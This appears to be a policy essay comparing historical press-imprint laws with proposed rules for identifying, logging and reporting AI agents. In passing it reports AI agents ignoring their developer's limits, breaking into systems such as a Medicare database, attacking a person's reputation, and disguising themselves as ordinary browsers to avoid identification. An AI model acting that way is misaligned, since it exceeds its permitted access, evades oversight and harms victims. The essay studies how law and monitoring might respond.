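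A duty to identify who is responsible for an agent would reach the person behind MJ Rathbun mainly through the companies that person used. An official can't send an order to someone whose name they don't know, but can order GitHub to ask for a contact before it lets an automated account publish. Someone who sees the project as an experiment might well give a real one, but someone out to damage a reputation could give a false name or host the blog in a country without the rule.

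OpenAI is as easy to find as Perplexity, but a law that applied to the company would not by itself have controlled what its agents did. The agents had already ignored OpenAI's own limits and would have had no more reason to follow a rule about identifying themselves. A legislator could still require OpenAI to do things that don't depend on the agents' cooperation, such as monitoring its tests, saving the records and notifying victims.

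### Identifiers, logs and reports

Requiring an AI agent to carry an identifier lets the person dealing with it learn, at the moment of contact, who is responsible for it or where to ask. This works only if the agent still carries the identifier when something goes wrong. The requirement therefore suits agents that need someone's consent, such as shopping agents, but is nearly useless against an agent that has stopped asking for consent.

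A duty to keep logs applies inside the company and becomes useful after an incident. In August, OpenAI could search for the Medicare breach only because it still had records of runs from June. Had it deleted them after a month, it and the Australian government might never have known about the breach. But logs don't help until somebody searches them. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed two further incidents as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

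A duty to report incidents requires the company to tell the victim or an official what it has found. In the Medicare case, 54 days passed before OpenAI is known to have documented the breach, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. If the law had required a report within three days of discovery, the agency would have received it by about 15 August instead of 10 September. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days.

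The law would also have to specify who receives the report. If OpenAI had written directly to the national cyber security centre, it would have avoided the unread inbox and five days of delay inside the agency. The report should say clearly that the company's own agent has already been inside the system, because staff who handle tips from the public may reasonably treat a "vulnerability" as something to fix before anyone uses it.

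Reporting duties are hard to enforce because a missing report leaves no trace. Nobody in Canberra could tell that OpenAI hadn't written in August, whereas anyone looking at a handbill in 1799 could see if the printer's name was missing. A company that discovers a break-in by its own agent may also fear that reporting it will lead to a police investigation. Regulators would therefore need the power to inspect logs, and the penalty for concealing an incident would have to be much worse than the consequences of reporting it. OpenAI did invite two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour at Hugging Face, which shows that independent checks are practical, although OpenAI chose the reviewers and agreed the terms itself.

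The harm to free expression depends on whose activity the logs contain. When OpenAI tests its own models, the logs show what the company asked for and what its software did, so no member of the public loses anonymity if an inspector reads them. A log of everything the Assistant does in Comet would show what each user searched for and bought. A legislature that wanted to prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face could require companies to log their own tests without requiring them to log what users do.

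## Where the comparison between printers and AI agents holds and where it fails

The table compares the eight cases. The marking laws are new and the 2026 bills are not yet in force, so their entries in the last three columns are based mostly on tests and forecasts.

| Case | Whom the rule names | Who checks | Penalty | Whom enforcement reached | Main evasion | Effect on lawful speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
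| England before 1695 | Printer, sometimes author | Stationers' Company, king's messengers | Loss of press, prison | Twyn, through a tip and the noise of his press | No name, or a foreign one | Hard to separate from licensing |
| Britain, 1799–1961 | Printer; customer in private records | Informers, later law officers | £20 a copy, later up to £5 | By printers' accounts, honest tradesmen | No name | Ruinous risk for small mistakes |
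| France and Germany | Manager or editor; French authors from 1850 | Prosecutors, police | Fines, prison | The named editor, whether or not he edited | Hired editors | Prison for satire; deposits too high for poor publishers |
| United States | Author, distributor or sponsor | Officials, often after an opponent complains | $10 for Talley, $100 for McIntyre | People with honest leaflets | Signing as a group, or not at all | Serious enough for courts to strike down several rules |
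| Britain and South Korea online | Britain: campaigner. South Korea: commenter, in private files | Britain: nobody beforehand. South Korea: credit agencies | Britain: fine. South Korea: fine on the website | Britain: nobody formally in 2024. South Korea: no clear fall in abuse | Britain: tiny or missing imprints. South Korea: borrowed identities, foreign sites | Britain: home addresses on view. South Korea: foreigners excluded, fear of leaks |
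| Marks on AI content | Provider in China and California | Platforms, checking software | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover in the EU | 13,000 accounts in China | Removing or forging marks | Readers doubt true work that carries a label |
| Agent bills | Provider or software company | Regulators, websites | Up to $53,000 per violation in one bill | Nobody yet | Imitating a browser | Risk for critics and researchers who use bots |
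| Four incidents | Nobody | Victims, companies' own staff | An injunction, since cancelled | Perplexity at once, OpenAI late, MJ Rathbun's operator never by name | Browser disguise, stolen credentials, anonymous account | Slight, since most of the agents acted rather than spoke |

### What several cases have in common

In Britain after 1799, in Ohio in 1988 and in the British election of 2024, anyone could already find most of the people who broke the rule. Officials have to find an offender before they can punish one, as the printers who petitioned Parliament in 1811 had already seen. Germany is the main exception, because its responsible editors gave prosecutors a defendant in cases about the content itself, such as the Magdeburg skit. Another exception is the signed leaflet of 1955, whose imprint led Labour to the man behind it.

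People with something to hide usually found an easy way to hide it. Printers made up false imprints, Korean commenters could use other people's registration numbers, and researchers forged text watermarks. France had more success when it tied the duty to identify a responsible person to money, by closing newspapers that didn't pay their fines, or to ownership, by requiring the publication director to be someone who owns or legally represents the business.

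Colorado's affidavits exposed people less than its name badges did, and OpenAI could find the Medicare breach only because it had kept its logs. Both are reasons to store records rather than publish names. But South Korea's Constitutional Court found that storing names could also deter people from speaking, and California leaked its charities' confidential filings. Stored records therefore protect speakers only if they contain little information and whoever holds them keeps them secure.

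### Forging a name and forging a signature

A printer could put someone else's name on a title page by setting a few pieces of type. A digital signature requires a secret key, so it protects reputable firms from impostors much better than an imprint did.

But operators are free to leave the signature off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Seven published a stable name and a range of addresses that websites could check, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, points out that voluntary signing is ineffective when agents don't identify themselves.

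Someone can also get a valid signature through a company that hides them. This is more like using a trade publisher after 1695 than printing a false imprint. Those publishers had real names and shops but might not know the author. If signatures become common, evasion will probably shift from forged names to missing names and front companies. Investigators would then have to find out who owns and pays for the company, which a signature cannot show.

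Otsuka and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy an agent together with its key. A website can't tell the copies apart unless the key is tied to particular hardware. This is a minor problem for a rule that names the operator, who can answer for a thousand copies of an agent as a printer did for a thousand copies of a pamphlet. But it becomes serious if a thief runs one of the copies, because the signature then identifies the operator it was stolen from.

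### Registered presses and downloaded models

Officials could try to keep track of presses in 1637 and 1799 because the equipment was heavy and noisy, and the craftsmen or dealers who supplied it had to report or record their customers.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its output. Few developers ask who is downloading them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only about 3.6% of downloads were of models that require users to accept conditions or share information first.

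Open-weight models are now widely used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of the main open language models by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Vercel, which passes developers' requests to many different models, reports that the open-weight share of the text it handled rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July. By August it was 56%, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). A SlashData survey in May found that 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models and 71% used closed ones, although only about half of the open-model users ran them in finished products.

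These figures are rough. Automated systems download the same model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it on its own machines for years counts only once. Vercel's figures cover only its own customers, who spent less than 9% of their money on open models in July. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". A registry would also need a count of the copies running where no company keeps a record, and nobody can count those.

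Internet scans find some of them. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the whole internet every day for a year, looking for machines that were open to strangers and ran Ollama, a program for using models on one's own computer. They found 152,137 addresses in all and 16,059 on the last day. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 internet-facing copies of OpenClaw, the agent program that MJ Rathbun apparently used. Many of these owners had probably exposed their machines by accident. Someone trying to hide an agent would take more care and would not appear in either count.

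A hidden agent can still be capable, since Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models only about four months behind closed ones. A legislature could require developers to build an identifier into the model, but users can modify models they download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing could strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model, and an identifier would probably be no harder to remove. Criminals already use modified models. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

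The comparison with presses works better for rented machines than for home computers. In the scans by Xu and colleagues, the five networks with the most exposed servers all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. Those companies have customer accounts, and requiring them to record who runs agents on their machines would resemble the 1637 requirement that landlords report a new printer. But about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of small models, many of which can run on a good home computer. Neighbours would not notice a laptop running a model, whereas L'Estrange's informant could hear Twyn's press at night.

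### Words that nobody read

Twyn swore he had never read the treatise he was printing, and a jury that included printers didn't believe him. Somebody in a print shop had to set every letter by hand, so a printer could know what a text said if he wanted to. But the operator of an AI agent may start it days before it writes anything, and the same instructions can produce different words each time.

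The operator may not understand every part of the agent either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes HubSpot's Breeze, a service that businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. A name on an agent's message is therefore good evidence of who started the agent, but weaker evidence than an imprint would be of who was willing to have those words published.

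Operators still decide how much to leave unread. Four of the browser agents in the index asked for the user's approval only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Sage could have required a person to approve every email before it went out. Gerland wanted to punish editors who left risky articles unread, and his argument fits an operator like Sage better than the hired editors, who had no power to stop anything. It doesn't fit a customer who uses a finished product and can't change its settings. If the law holds someone responsible for unread output, it should name whoever could have turned on review.

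### Foreign imprints, foreign models and foreign hosts

A false Cologne imprint suggested that the people responsible were out of reach, which a Chinese model inside an American product does not do. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor, as companies that use such models. A customer with a complaint about Airbnb's assistant can still take it to Airbnb, so the model is more like imported type than like a foreign printer.

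A rule that named only the model's maker would often point to the wrong company. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Many of these models are open-weight, so their makers may never have heard of the agents that use them. The House Homeland Security Committee says people can also adapt and rename a downloaded model and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committee mentions a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool with a DeepSeek model, so the banks could not have identified the attacker from the name of the model's maker.

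Renting a server in a country without an identification rule is closer to using a foreign press. But someone had to bring a foreign book into the country and sell it, and Defoe's scheme would have treated the last seller as its author. An email from a foreign server needs no local seller, so the sender can avoid identification as long as the agent only sends messages. To buy goods or publish on a large platform, the agent has to deal with a company that local courts can reach, and that company can ask for identification.

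### Refusing an agent at once

A website's software can easily refuse an unsigned request before the agent has seen a page, whereas a magistrate in 1799 could act on an unsigned handbill only after somebody had handed it out. No press law had a comparable check. The risk of being refused gives operators a reason to identify themselves that doesn't depend on a prosecutor.

Printers usually had a reason to lie about their identity only when the text was dangerous, but an AI agent now often has one even when it is fetching an ordinary page. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 4,705 popular websites under different names, at nearly the same moment and with the same software. When their program identified itself as ChatGPT-User, 21.2% of the sites refused it, compared with 5.7% when it used the name of a made-up research bot and 0.5% when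 it used that of the Firefox browser. In a smaller sample, 61% of the refusals under AI names disappeared when the program identified itself as Chrome.

The sites may have been refusing an impostor rather than an AI agent, since the researchers' program only claimed to be ChatGPT. To test this, Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's real Claude service, which uses addresses that Anthropic publishes, request 180 pages that sites had refused to give their imitation of Claude. The real service received 77% of them. Being able to prove an agent's identity therefore makes a large difference, at least for one well-known company. The researchers expect signatures to give small operators the same benefit, but sites may still refuse an agent with a valid signature if they don't know the firm behind it.

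That decision would belong largely to a few companies. Cloudflare and its competitor Akamai handled traffic for 49% of the sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals. When agents fetching pages for users were refused, 88% of the refusals came from sites whose published rules for bots didn't forbid those agents. In this respect, automated refusal is more like the licensing of 1637 than the imprint of 1799, because a gatekeeper decides beforehand and seldom publishes the reason. This harms readers, whose agents get an error message instead of the page.

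### A public name on every output

If a law required every message and web request from an agent to carry its operator's name, large companies would mostly comply, as Britain's national parties did with imprint rules in 2024, and small operators would make more mistakes, as local parties did. For now, small operators that gave their names honestly would also lose access to many websites, while companies that can prove their names would lose much less.

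People who expect trouble would leave off the name of whoever is responsible. Lord Chelmsford's libellers did this in the nineteenth century, and someone today could do the same by running a downloaded model at home and sending its messages from an ordinary email account. Websites that required a signature would stop some of these people, but that would not protect anyone who received the emails.

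McIntyre's case suggests that private critics who run their own agents, such as the tenant with the broken heating, would suffer most. Limiting the duty to businesses and other organisations would spare them. The duty would still have applied to Sage, which had no wish to hide and would probably have signed, as the man behind the 1955 leaflet did. A public name would have given Rob Pike someone to complain to without a lawyer or a court order. Neither of the other two designs would have made that possible.

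### A hidden identifier that opens only by legal order

Here the output carries a code, and a provider, host or registry releases the name behind it only when a court approves. Otsuka and colleagues describe a way to reveal even less to websites. An agent can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing anything else, and websites can't use the proofs to link its visits. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents send the name of their software with each request, describe the user as anonymous, and carry a separate token linked to the user's account.

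Compliance would be high among agents that run on commercial services, because a few companies could attach the codes for all their customers. An agent on a private machine would have no code unless it used a service that issued one. Determined evaders would register under somebody else's identity. South Korea's experience supports this prediction and also suggests that the first person a court identified might be innocent.

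The harm would depend on how much the record contained and how easily people could open it. A list of every user would be as tempting to thieves as South Korea's files were, while a list of operators would be more like Colorado's affidavits. A truthful critic could expect to stay anonymous under the *Dendrite* test, but not under the subpoena rule in the New York crawler bill. But a strict test requires victims to spend time and money. Scott Shambaugh would have had to go to court to learn who ran MJ Rathbun, and he might have found only a false name.

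### Verified identity for payments and other high-stakes actions

The narrowest design lets agents read and write without identification but requires a verified person or company to approve a payment, a new account or a transfer of confidential data. Nearly everyone who wanted the transaction would comply, because the shop or bank could otherwise refuse it. The closest precedent is the French rule of 1850 on unpaid fines, which worked without officials having to find out who really ran the newspaper.

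Some of the tools for this exist. Otsuka and colleagues describe a method in which an identity service sends a request to the customer's registered phone, so the customer can approve a step long after giving the agent its task. They think the method can't keep up with the number of actions that autonomous agents take, which is a reason to keep the list of high-stakes actions short.

Thieves would use stolen accounts, and others would pay to borrow someone else's, as German newspapers paid men to go to prison. The rule would harm people who can't prove who they are, like the foreigners whom South Korea's checks excluded. It would put little lawful speech at risk, but it would have done nothing about the email to Pike, the attack on Shambaugh or OpenAI's two break-ins.

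Paying and reading may not remain separate, however. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, 3.9% of the refusals were requests for payment before the agent could see the page. Requiring a verified name for every such payment would create a record of what people read. Legislators could prevent this by exempting small payments, or by letting the agent's provider pay the website without passing on the user's name.
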